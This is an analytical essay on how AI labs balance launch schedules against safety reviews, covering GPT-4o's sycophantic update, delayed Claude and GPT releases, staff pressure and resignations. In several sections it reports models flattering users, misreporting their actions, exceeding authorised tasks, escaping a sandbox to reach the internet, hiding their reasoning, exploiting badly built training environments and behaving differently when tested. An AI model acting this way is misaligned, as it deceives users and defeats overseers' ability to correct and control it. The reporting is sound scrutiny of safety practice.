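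The delay is good evidence that a late warning can stop a launch, at least for a short time and for a danger the company had decided in advance to take seriously. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would have done if the answer had still been unclear after ten days.

Three months later, Anthropic faced that situation with Claude Opus 4. In uplift trials, the model helped novices plan biological weapons significantly better than Google search or earlier models did. Kaplan said the company wasn't sure the model was dangerous but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic launched it under ASL-3, with stronger protection against theft and additional AI systems that scan conversations for help with weapons.

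The company could launch because it had been preparing these safeguards while the model was still in development. "We're trying to be proactively prepared," Kaplan told Perrigo earlier that month, explaining that Anthropic didn't want its safety rules to affect customers. Anthropic argues that the policy gives it a commercial reason to finish safeguards in time, because it can't release the model without them. That incentive depends on a credible threat of delay, which is one reason critics objected when version 3.0 weakened that threat.

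Ready-made safeguards also let a lab launch a model without settling whether it is dangerous, but the lab then depends on those safeguards working. Before the launch, a bounty programme had revealed one way to bypass them all at once, which Anthropic fixed. Kaplan acknowledged that a single person who got through could do enormous harm.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o even though its expert testers had noticed something wrong with it. The update flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

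OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the decision. Before the launch, the company used several kinds of test:

- Automated evaluations measured abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as the model's personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
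- Safety evaluations looked mainly for help with deliberate misuse, and also covered conversations about subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the update so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with those of people using the old version.

The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But some of the experts reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process didn't include a test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work hadn't yet reached the people who approved launches.

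OpenAI then chose the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". The post-mortem doesn't identify who made the decision. The decision probably fell outside the Safety Advisory Group's main work, because the Preparedness Framework deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The A/B test was a poor check on the experts' concern because people often enjoy flattery, and a flattering model can score well with the users it misleads. The training had the same weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy under control.

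Working in parallel may also have contributed. OpenAI's teams often test many small changes to a model separately and then combine them. In this update, changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model sycophantic. Results from testing the changes separately didn't carry over to the combined model, just as results from a checkpoint may not carry over to a release candidate. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but without a test for sycophancy.

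The post-mortem doesn't list a lack of time as a cause. Obsolete reported that days before OpenAI withdrew the update, an employee boasted on X that it was the quickest the company had ever shipped to its main 4o model. That shows the company valued speed, but an update can be quick because the work was efficient or because tests were shortened. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to find out why the experts were uneasy. A few days might have been enough to write some test conversations in which a good assistant should disagree with the user.

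OpenAI began the launch on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see from users' reactions that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

The company then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or expert judgement. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an early trial for volunteers. Under the new rule, a tester with a vague but serious concern has grounds to ask for a delay, but whoever decides which vague concerns are serious will still have a launch date to meet.

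### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. The model was intended for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool, and was due in October 2026. OpenAI announced the decision on September 28. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and most of the details come from its interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

Internal tests had found GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive than its predecessor. It didn't always report its actions accurately. It sometimes went beyond the task a user had authorised without asking, and tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Jain said it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

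The model had also become more useful because it was less likely to give up before finishing a task. But an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when the obstacle is a limit on what it is allowed to do. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

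The reports don't make clear who stopped the launch. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the concerns to the company's researchers and quoted Jain's explanation, but didn't say whether Jain, the Safety Advisory Group or Altman had made the decision. Under the April 2025 framework, the final decision would have been made by Altman or someone he designated. Beaumont described the release as delayed, while other outlets called it abandoned. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, so some of the work may appear in a later version.

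The testers of GPT-6.1 Astra had stronger evidence than the experts who doubted the GPT-4o update in 2025. They could compare the model with its predecessor on the same evaluations and point to a decline. The earlier experts had only an impression, and the available numbers contradicted it. The decision on Astra fits OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour, but it doesn't test the harder part of that promise, which is blocking a launch over warnings that nobody can yet measure.

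The delay may also have done OpenAI less harm than it appeared to. OpenAI announced it before the launch month had begun, and customers already had GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. It had paused training on its most capable models the week before because of an escape involving a different model, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A launch followed by another incident would have been very damaging at that moment. In the terms above, *H* was unusually high and *D* was fairly low, so it is hard to tell from this decision how OpenAI would treat the same test results in a calmer month, with a rival's launch expected and no earlier version to sell.

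## Leaving part of the review until after launch

A lab that has doubts about a model can also launch it to a few customers first and continue the review while they use it, then repair or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. This can be sensible, but it can also be an excuse for skipping tests that the lab could have run before the launch.

Most of these methods work only while the model stays on the lab's own computers. Customers then use it through an app or an API, an interface that connects other software to the model, so the lab can refuse a request, close an account or quickly change the model. OpenAI said in its 2024 safety update that selling access this way helps it enforce its policies. It also described using AI models to watch for abuse, and said it had worked with Microsoft to expose misuse by state-backed groups.

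Monitoring finds only what the lab looks for, so labs also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Once a lab knows about a fault, the quickest repair is usually a new filter or a change to the model's standing instructions. Retraining takes longer, and the lab then has to test the retrained model. The lab can also roll back to the previous version, as OpenAI did about five days after it began launching the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A rollback helps only if the old version is still available and doesn't have the same fault.

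### Letting a few customers in first

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. In internal tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some of which human reviewers had missed for decades. Anthropic gave access to about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. Nine weeks later, it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that block dangerous requests about hacking, biology and chemistry.

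Restricting access greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, and the lab knows who they are. It also lets defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Nine weeks is long enough to fix some software, though many organisations take longer to install a fix than developers take to write it.

Limiting a release to a few customers doesn't protect anyone from what the model does inside the lab. Before any partner had access to Mythos, an early version escaped its sandbox during a test, reached the internet without permission and emailed the researcher in charge to report its success.

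A trial with vetted partners also provides little evidence of how a model will behave with the general public, because the partners are an unusual group of users. Fifty security teams may learn a great deal about how well the model finds software flaws, but they are unlikely to ask it for advice about a divorce or a child's fever.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. Customers could use the model for ordinary work while OpenAI continued to study the dangerous abilities. But this protection is weaker than a closed customer list. An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos in April first had to obtain a partner's access, whereas an Astra customer already has the model and only needs to get past its refusals. The model also has to refuse attackers without refusing engineers who are checking their own company's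 software, though both may type the same request.

Outsiders will test such a barrier soon after launch. The day after Fable 5 was released, someone published a technique on X that supposedly got around its safeguards. Anthropic examined it and said it revealed only minor flaws that were already known. The US government was more concerned, and on June 12 it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, the company disabled both models for all customers.

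Whether or not the order was justified, the episode shows that a lab can shut off a model it hosts within days of launch, but it can't take back what customers learned or built in the meantime.

### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that real use reveals failures that no laboratory test finds. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company must test systems in the real world because theory alone cannot predict every future problem. OpenAI had reached a similar view from its work with GPT-3, which it opened to developers in 2020. It reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that experience with customers exposed limitations in existing tests.

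Some of this is a matter of numbers. Suppose that a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of every million:

| Stage | Conversations | What the lab can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 10,000 | A 1 percent chance of seeing the fault at all |
| Trial with 50 partners | 1 million | A 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once |
| Public release | 100 million a day | About 100 cases on the first day |

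These figures are invented, and they assume that testers choose conversations at random. Good red teamers do much better because they search where they expect faults. Even so, a lab can't search for a fault that nobody has imagined, and the public will come across it by accident.

Real use also shows how common a fault is. A recent OpenAI article, as summarised by the news site RBC-Ukraine, compares three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observation of real use, and audits in which AI agents look for bad behaviour. Fixed tests are good for comparing successive models, but they cover only known risks. The audits can find new faults, but they don't show how often users would encounter them. OpenAI concluded that the three together provide stronger evidence than any one alone.

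Observing models after launch is even more important when they can recognise a test, because test results can then overstate or understate how safely they behave in real use. Models may behave better when they know they are being tested. But in research that the article describes, models that reasoned more about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model also supports the argument. The company reports that improving the model on evaluations drawn from its failures during staff use made it behave more safely in real use. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own work, but it describes the cycle that iterative deployment is supposed to produce.

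OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* argues that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people can discuss the technology more usefully once they have used it.

None of this justifies skipping a test that the lab could have run before launch. Leaving such a test to the public compresses the safety review, even if the lab calls it iterative deployment. OpenAI, for example, could have tested its GPT-4o update for sycophancy before releasing it.

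The argument also depends on each model being similar enough to the last for lessons to carry over. OpenAI has described progress towards highly capable AI as continuous, with developers making the next system safe by learning from the current one. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi objects that there may be important breaks between models, after which old safeguards stop working or no longer match the threat. He argues that developers who wait for visible harm while abilities grow exponentially will inevitably respond too late.

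### David Robinson's objection

On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express.

Robinson describes iterative deployment as trial and error, which he says "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He adds that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable.

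The first claim is nearly true by definition, because a lab that learns from failures needs some failures to learn from. OpenAI could accept it and reply that each failure makes the next one less likely. So the dispute is about the second claim. Suppose one generation of models causes ten failures, each doing one unit of harm. If the lessons halve the number of failures in every new generation, but the models' greater ability triples the harm each failure does, total harm still rises from 10 units to 15 and then to 22.5. If the harm of each failure only doubled, the total would stay at 10.

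Nobody has measured either rate. Robinson supports his claim with examples, including the attack on Hugging Face and the later training run in which an automatic shutdown failed. Both were serious, and worse than a chatbot that flatters people, but they happened during testing and training rather than after a public launch. They are good evidence against relying on fixing problems afterward, wherever a model is running, but they don't show that releasing models to customers in stages makes failures worse.

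Robinson wants AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He argues that AI companies don't know how to do this but people in other industries do. He asks for "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He also calls for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

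Robinson's comparison with aviation and nuclear power supports him less than it seems to, because those industries also relied on trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that they learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people. Robinson's best answer is that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown. Investigators can study a crashed aircraft and change the next one, but there might be no such opportunity after an AI system had permanently escaped human control. How much weight this answer deserves depends on how likely such an escape is, and experts disagree widely about that.

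Robinson was well placed to see what OpenAI tested and what it told the public. His job was to explain technical teams' work to outsiders, and he isn't a programmer, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) notes. He has acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but says he alone decided to speak out, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also cited stronger security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and better live monitoring.

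Each side can cite OpenAI's recent conduct. The company paused training in September 2026 after an escape, which fits Robinson's description of a company that acts once something has gone wrong. But it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before any customer had used the model. It released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after announcing that decision, so withholding one model didn't stop its launches.

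### When learning after launch works

Leaving part of a review until after launch is reasonable if the harm from a failure is small, the lab will notice it quickly, and the lab can undo it. All three conditions have to hold, because a weakness in one undermines the others.

If a fault appears in one conversation per million, and a lab with 100 million conversations a day needs three days to notice it and two to repair it, about 500 people will encounter it. That may be acceptable if the model gives them a rude answer, but not if it gives them a workable plan for a biological weapon. One reader could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and rolling back the model wouldn't take the plan away from people who had already read it.

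How quickly a harm is detected after launch depends on who suffers it. Users complained about the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because they could see the flattery in their own conversations. A fraudster who gets good help from a model has no reason to report it, and his victims may never learn that he used one. Harm that builds up slowly, such as a lonely person's growing dependence on a chatbot, can also continue for months without any single conversation looking alarming.

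A developer can't fully reverse the release of a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor requests, close accounts or install a filter. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a week later, the developer can publish a safer version, but the people who most want the dangerous one can keep and share it.

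Publishing a model's weights has benefits, such as letting independent researchers examine the model without asking its developer for access. But before publishing them, the developer has to finish any test whose result might stop the release, including tests of what the model can do after someone has retrained it to be harmful.

Developers can publish a model's weights in stages. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four versions of increasing size over about nine months, and watched for misuse between releases. It could not recall the weights once they were out, but it could have stopped before the largest version. OpenAI later wrote that its caution had suited a world in which AI advances in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, a former employee who worked on the release, replied that the caution had been entirely consistent with iterative deployment.

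### Late and missing safety reports

When a lab continues its review after launch, outsiders need to know which parts it had finished by then. The system card should include this, but labs sometimes publish the card late or not at all.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on March 25, 2025. It published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing and red teaming. Outside experts told TechCrunch that the card had too little detail for them to judge the risks.

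OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model. In May, the company opened a web page for safety test results and promised to update it over time.

OpenAI's explanation is better than Google's. In 2023, both companies voluntarily committed to the White House to publish reports on significant new models more powerful than anything then available. OpenAI had a reasonable case that GPT-4.1 fell outside this commitment, since it already sold more capable models. It was harder for Google to explain why its best model didn't need a report on the day the public could start using it.

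Neither case proves that the tests were late. Staff can finish testing on time and then spend weeks writing and checking the report and removing confidential details. The GPT-4o system card, for instance, appeared more than a month after the red teaming ended. A card published on launch day may also describe rushed tests.

A late report is harmful in itself. Customers have to decide whether to trust the model without knowing what the lab found, during the weeks when its faults are least familiar. Outside researchers can't point out a missing test before millions of people start using the model. A lab that doesn't have to publish by launch day also has one less reason to finish the work by then.

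The rules are stricter now. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. The law defines a frontier model mainly by the computing power used in training, so a company can no longer exempt a model just by saying it isn't at the frontier. Calling a release experimental is also unlikely to exempt it, unless outsiders receive the model primarily to develop or evaluate it. The EU's Code of Practice also requires signatories to report on a model's risks by the time it goes on the market, but they send that report to the Commission's AI Office and needn't publish it in full.

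## Pressure on safety and product staff

A law that requires a safety report by launch day gives the report's writers a firmer deadline but doesn't get them the model any sooner. If training overruns, they have less time to do their work. Staff therefore absorb some of the strain of a tight schedule, through long hours and arguments with colleagues, before it affects the tests.

### Where the strain arises

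Long hours can hide how much a safety review has been compressed. Suppose each tester has 120 hours of work planned over three weeks, but the model arrives so late that only ten days remain. By working 12 hours a day with no days off, the testers can still finish every test, and the lab can truthfully say it skipped none. But they have no time to repeat a test that gave an odd result or discuss the result with someone who knows more.

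The same specialists may also serve several launches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab's only biosecurity team needs three weeks to test each release candidate. Model A is due at the start of week 1. Model B is due at the start of week 5 and launches at the end of week 7. If A arrives two weeks late and the lab postpones A's launch to protect its tests, the team is busy until the end of week 5. Model B arrives on time but gets two weeks of testing instead of three, because of a delay that doesn't appear in B's own schedule.

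David Robinson, who used to oversee OpenAI's safety reports, wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", according to *‘Time for trial and error is over’* in The Business Times.

Product engineers face a different problem, because a safety finding can delay or undo finished work. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice feature at the launch in May 2024, and many users expected to get it immediately. Further safety tests then delayed it until the autumn, as The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported. Engineers could demonstrate the feature but not release it, and customers wanted to know where it was.

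Anyone who raises a safety objection has to ask colleagues to stop work. Axios reported that in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop an evaluation, and they let it continue. An objection at a launch would hold up many more people.

Some colleagues may already be tired of objections. The Fortune article *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that some OpenAI employees hoped for less conflict as colleagues they considered too academic, or too worried about safety, left the company. These employees' complaint may have been fair if past objections had delayed products for little reason. But a tester who knows that colleagues feel this way will hesitate to raise a vague doubt.

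### One week to test GPT-4o

The GPT-4o launch is the best-documented case of this pressure, partly because a representative of the team responsible for the tests confirmed much of what critics said. The tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework.

In July 2024, three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush tests to meet a launch date the company's leaders had chosen. Testers fitted the work into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party to celebrate the launch. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three told the Post.

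Many employees expected the model to pass. What dismayed them was that OpenAI seemed to treat its new procedure as an afterthought.

The team's representative, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed". He said a week was enough to complete them, and he described several preparations:

- In April, he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, agreed on a fallback. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
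- A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing so that it could start as soon as the model arrived.
- The team booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be limited time to analyse the results.

The first three are sensible ways to prepare for a late model. The warning to the advisory group is different, because reviewers were told to expect less time for the same amount of work.

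The fallback also makes the party look less reckless, since OpenAI would have had a tested version to launch on the same day. But the plan depended on testers finding the problem and interpreting the results before launch day, confidently enough to call them alarming.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She pointed to extensive testing inside and outside the company. Outside red teamers had indeed been working on checkpoints since early March, as OpenAI disclosed in the system card, so the single week was far from the only testing GPT-4o received. The launch combined overlap and compression:

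| Work on GPT-4o | When | How it fitted the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teaming | Early March to late June 2024 | Overlapped with training, then with public use |
| Rehearsals for the catastrophic-risk tests | From a few weeks before launch | Overlapped with the wait for the model |
| Catastrophic-risk tests on the new model | One week | Compressed |
| Safety Advisory Group's analysis | Limited time after the tests | Compressed |

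Held and the employees could both be right, because testers may have run every test on their list and still had too little time to check what the results meant. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, and the representative said that afterwards his team had agreed, "Let's not do it again." Less than a year later, o3's testers complained that they had only days to evaluate it.

### Longer hours and a disputed result

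The Wall Street Journal returned to the subject in late September 2024. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) summarizes the Journal's story as covering rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. A few days later, Kahn and colleagues added new details and wrote that multiple sources had independently confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline for GPT-4o.

One source said that teams had nine days for the safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the deadline. Another source's figure of one week may differ only because the sources started counting at different points. The hours are harder to take literally, since few people could work 180 hours in nine days, the equivalent of four and a half ordinary working weeks. The 20-hour figure may describe only the worst days, or a team working in shifts.

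Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time, the source said. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date couldn't change. If this account is right, testers had relied on one executive's willingness to delay a launch when they needed more time.

OpenAI scheduled its event for May 13, the day before Google was due to present new AI products at its developer conference. The sources blamed the timing on Google's conference, but OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

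According to Fortune's source, the tests weren't entirely finished or verified when GPT-4o launched, although the preliminary finding was that it was safe to release. The most serious claim is that a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning the model's ability to change people's views or get them to act. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", but the researcher told colleagues that it might be "high". The company had said it would not release a model with a high rating on any of its measures.

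OpenAI disputed this account, saying it had followed a deliberate process. It stood by the medium rating and attributed the higher ratings to a flaw in the later tests' method. It also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. That is weak evidence about persuasion, because people may never notice that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief.

The published accounts don't describe the flaw, so outsiders can't tell which rating was correct. If OpenAI is right, a rushed test produced the correct rating and a later one was wrong. Even so, the company was still trying to determine the correct rating after releasing the model. With another two weeks before launch, its researchers might have found the flaw or confirmed the danger while the fallback was still available.

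The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, which also conflicts with the claim that they were unfinished at launch. Both sources were anonymous, and no published log of the tests shows which account is correct.

### Staff objections to o1

Similar arguments arose over o1, which OpenAI announced on September 12, 2024. A source told Kahn and colleagues that some staff thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. Many of the teams under Murati felt nobody had really shaped it into a product. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to release it almost as soon as training ended, largely to impress investors, and the objections failed.

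The complaint about the product shows that a rushed launch can leave both safety and product staff with unfinished work, so pressure doesn't always set the two groups against each other. The source said the post-training team was still refining o1 after its release, although the team normally finishes this step first.

OpenAI responded with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone. They said the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely. The company also disagreed with many of the article's characterisations. Murati and her colleagues Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph left that month. Murati's spokesperson denied that stress or the rush to release models had influenced her decision to leave.

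### Seven weeks to build Codex

The most detailed account from the product side is more positive. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had founded a company, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and helped build Codex, its programming tool. French-Owen (2025) wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the team went from its first lines of code to a public launch in seven weeks.

In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. By February it had several internal prototypes and felt pressure to release one. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to help, and a week later two teams merged in what he calls a slightly chaotic way.

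He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, woke with his newborn at 5:30, and was back in the office at 7. He also worked most weekends, and it was probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade. The night before the launch, five people stayed until 4 a.m. to get the software running, then returned for an announcement at 8.

The core team had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager. When it needed more help to meet its launch date, ChatGPT managers lent it two experienced engineers the next day. Lending engineers is a good way to keep a launch on schedule, but it left ChatGPT with two fewer people for its own work. Borrowing staff also works better for software engineers than for testers with rare expertise, who may have no equivalent on another team.

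French-Owen calls the launch one of the highlights of his career and praises nearly everyone he worked with. People can choose to work very long hours because they like their colleagues and believe in the product, so the hours alone don't prove that managers forced anyone. He had also chosen to work this way before, and compares the sprint to his time at Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups. A colleague who wanted more time with a new baby might have described the same seven weeks differently.

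He also defends OpenAI on safety. He found more safety work there than people might expect from reading its critics. Many staff were building protections against practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, while fewer worked on theoretical risks such as AI systems seeking power. The company never published most of this work, and he thought it should publish more. He wrote that everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing.

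His account is first-hand and signed, which makes it more useful than an anonymous remark, but he says he saw only a small part of a large company. He had left three weeks earlier on good terms and said he might be drawn back. He doesn't say how safety review fitted into the seven weeks. During that time the team gave Codex internet access and a specially trained model, both of which could change the risks. A seven-week build leaves testers little time with the finished version unless the company delays the launch.

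### When reviewers fall behind

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how reviewers can fall behind even without a launch date. Reinforcement learning takes place in "environments", which combine a task with a way of scoring it, and a badly built one can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Software flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems were arriving faster than staff could remove or fix them.

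In April, Anthropic began a pause of about a month on all changes to the environments it used for its production models. While engineers rebuilt the system, the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems and allowed them into another training run only after they had been fixed and approved again.

Halting new work was more useful than telling reviewers to work faster, because reviewers could catch up and the people who had created the problems had to help fix them. Reviewers still missed some problems. Anthropic later found that they had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say that overwork caused these mistakes, but reviewers with long queues have an obvious reason to clear doubtful cases quickly.

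Anthropic also began moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work that spring, months before the incidents it disclosed in July. Researchers from pre-training and reinforcement learning moved too. The company had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. By early summer, most of the reassigned teams had met the conditions for returning.

This is strong evidence that a lab can find more people for safety-related work when its leaders give that work priority. Some of the burden fell on product development, and the extra staff didn't close every gap. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and the July incidents happened in evaluations of that kind. An engineer from a product team can tighten access to a server, but probably can't judge whether a model's answer would help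 someone grow a dangerous virus.

### Doubts about unreleased models

By November 2026, some employees doubted that any amount of testing would be enough. In the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models.

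The sources described models that were hard to contain in internal tests and sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully," one researcher said of models that become smarter than people. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most advanced models for internal use.

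This complaint differs from the one about GPT-4o in 2024, when staff wanted more time to run tests they trusted. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, an extra month of the same tests won't reassure anyone. Researchers would need time to invent better methods, and nobody can reliably predict how long that would take.

Schedules still add to the pressure. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. It cited a delay to the pre-training of a recent model, which had allowed more time for security.

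Anthropic wrote in August that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a public letter calling for companies to coordinate the pace of development. Some leaders therefore share their employees' concern about pace, but the two groups may still disagree about whether the company should slow down while its rivals carry on.

### What departures can show

OpenAI has lost several prominent safety researchers, but their resignations don't all concern rushed reviews. Jan Leike left days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had helped lead a team that studied how to control AI systems far more capable than GPT-4o, so his criticism was about the company's priorities in general. William Saunders, who had resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work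 done to meet shipping dates, according to the Sun Journal.

Some departures have other causes. Drawing on interviews with 10 current and former employees, Criddle (2026) reported in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that senior staff had left after the company moved resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT. French-Owen attributed about 70 percent of leaders' departures to growth alone, since nearly all leaders' jobs had changed drastically over two or three years. That is one engineer's guess, but a company that triples in size within a year would probably lose some managers even if nobody objected to its safety work.

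*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate of staff turnover by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. He said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that could do most valuable work, and that only about 16 remained by that August. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, though he said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons.

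The group lost 14 of its 30 people in a few months. OpenAI grew from fewer than 800 employees in November 2023 to nearly 1,800 by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. On these figures, the group shrank from roughly 4 percent of the staff to 1 percent, although the dates for the group and the company don't match exactly.

The estimate doesn't cover everyone at OpenAI who worked on safety. Kokotajlo acknowledged that others worked on the safety of current models, and they are the people most likely to test a release. Five weeks later, Fortune wrote that nearly half of OpenAI's "safety researchers" had resigned, without limiting the claim to those working on AGI safety. If Fortune relied on Kokotajlo's count, it made a loss in one specialised group sound like a loss across all safety research.

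Counting resignations can also miss changes that matter to a review. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, and gave up the job within a year. He stayed at OpenAI as an intern to return to hands-on technical work, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a post from the newsletter Obsolete. The team lost an experienced leader, but a count of departures would not include him. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, did leave the company, but they went to Anthropic, so a rival lab gained some of the safety researchers OpenAI lost.

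### What unnamed sources can show

Claims about a specific event are more reliable when the sources were in a position to know and someone else confirms what they say. Three people are enough to establish that OpenAI planned a party before it had test results, if they saw the invitation. The claim that testing lasted one week is well supported, because the representative who defended the testing gave the same length of time as the critics. The claim about 20-hour days has weaker support, and the persuasion finding remains in dispute.

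A claim about what "many employees" think needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose two labs each have 2,000 staff. At one, 3 percent (60 people) believe that safety reviews are too rushed, and at the other, 60 percent (1,200 people) do. A reporter could find 25 worried employees at either lab and write much the same story.

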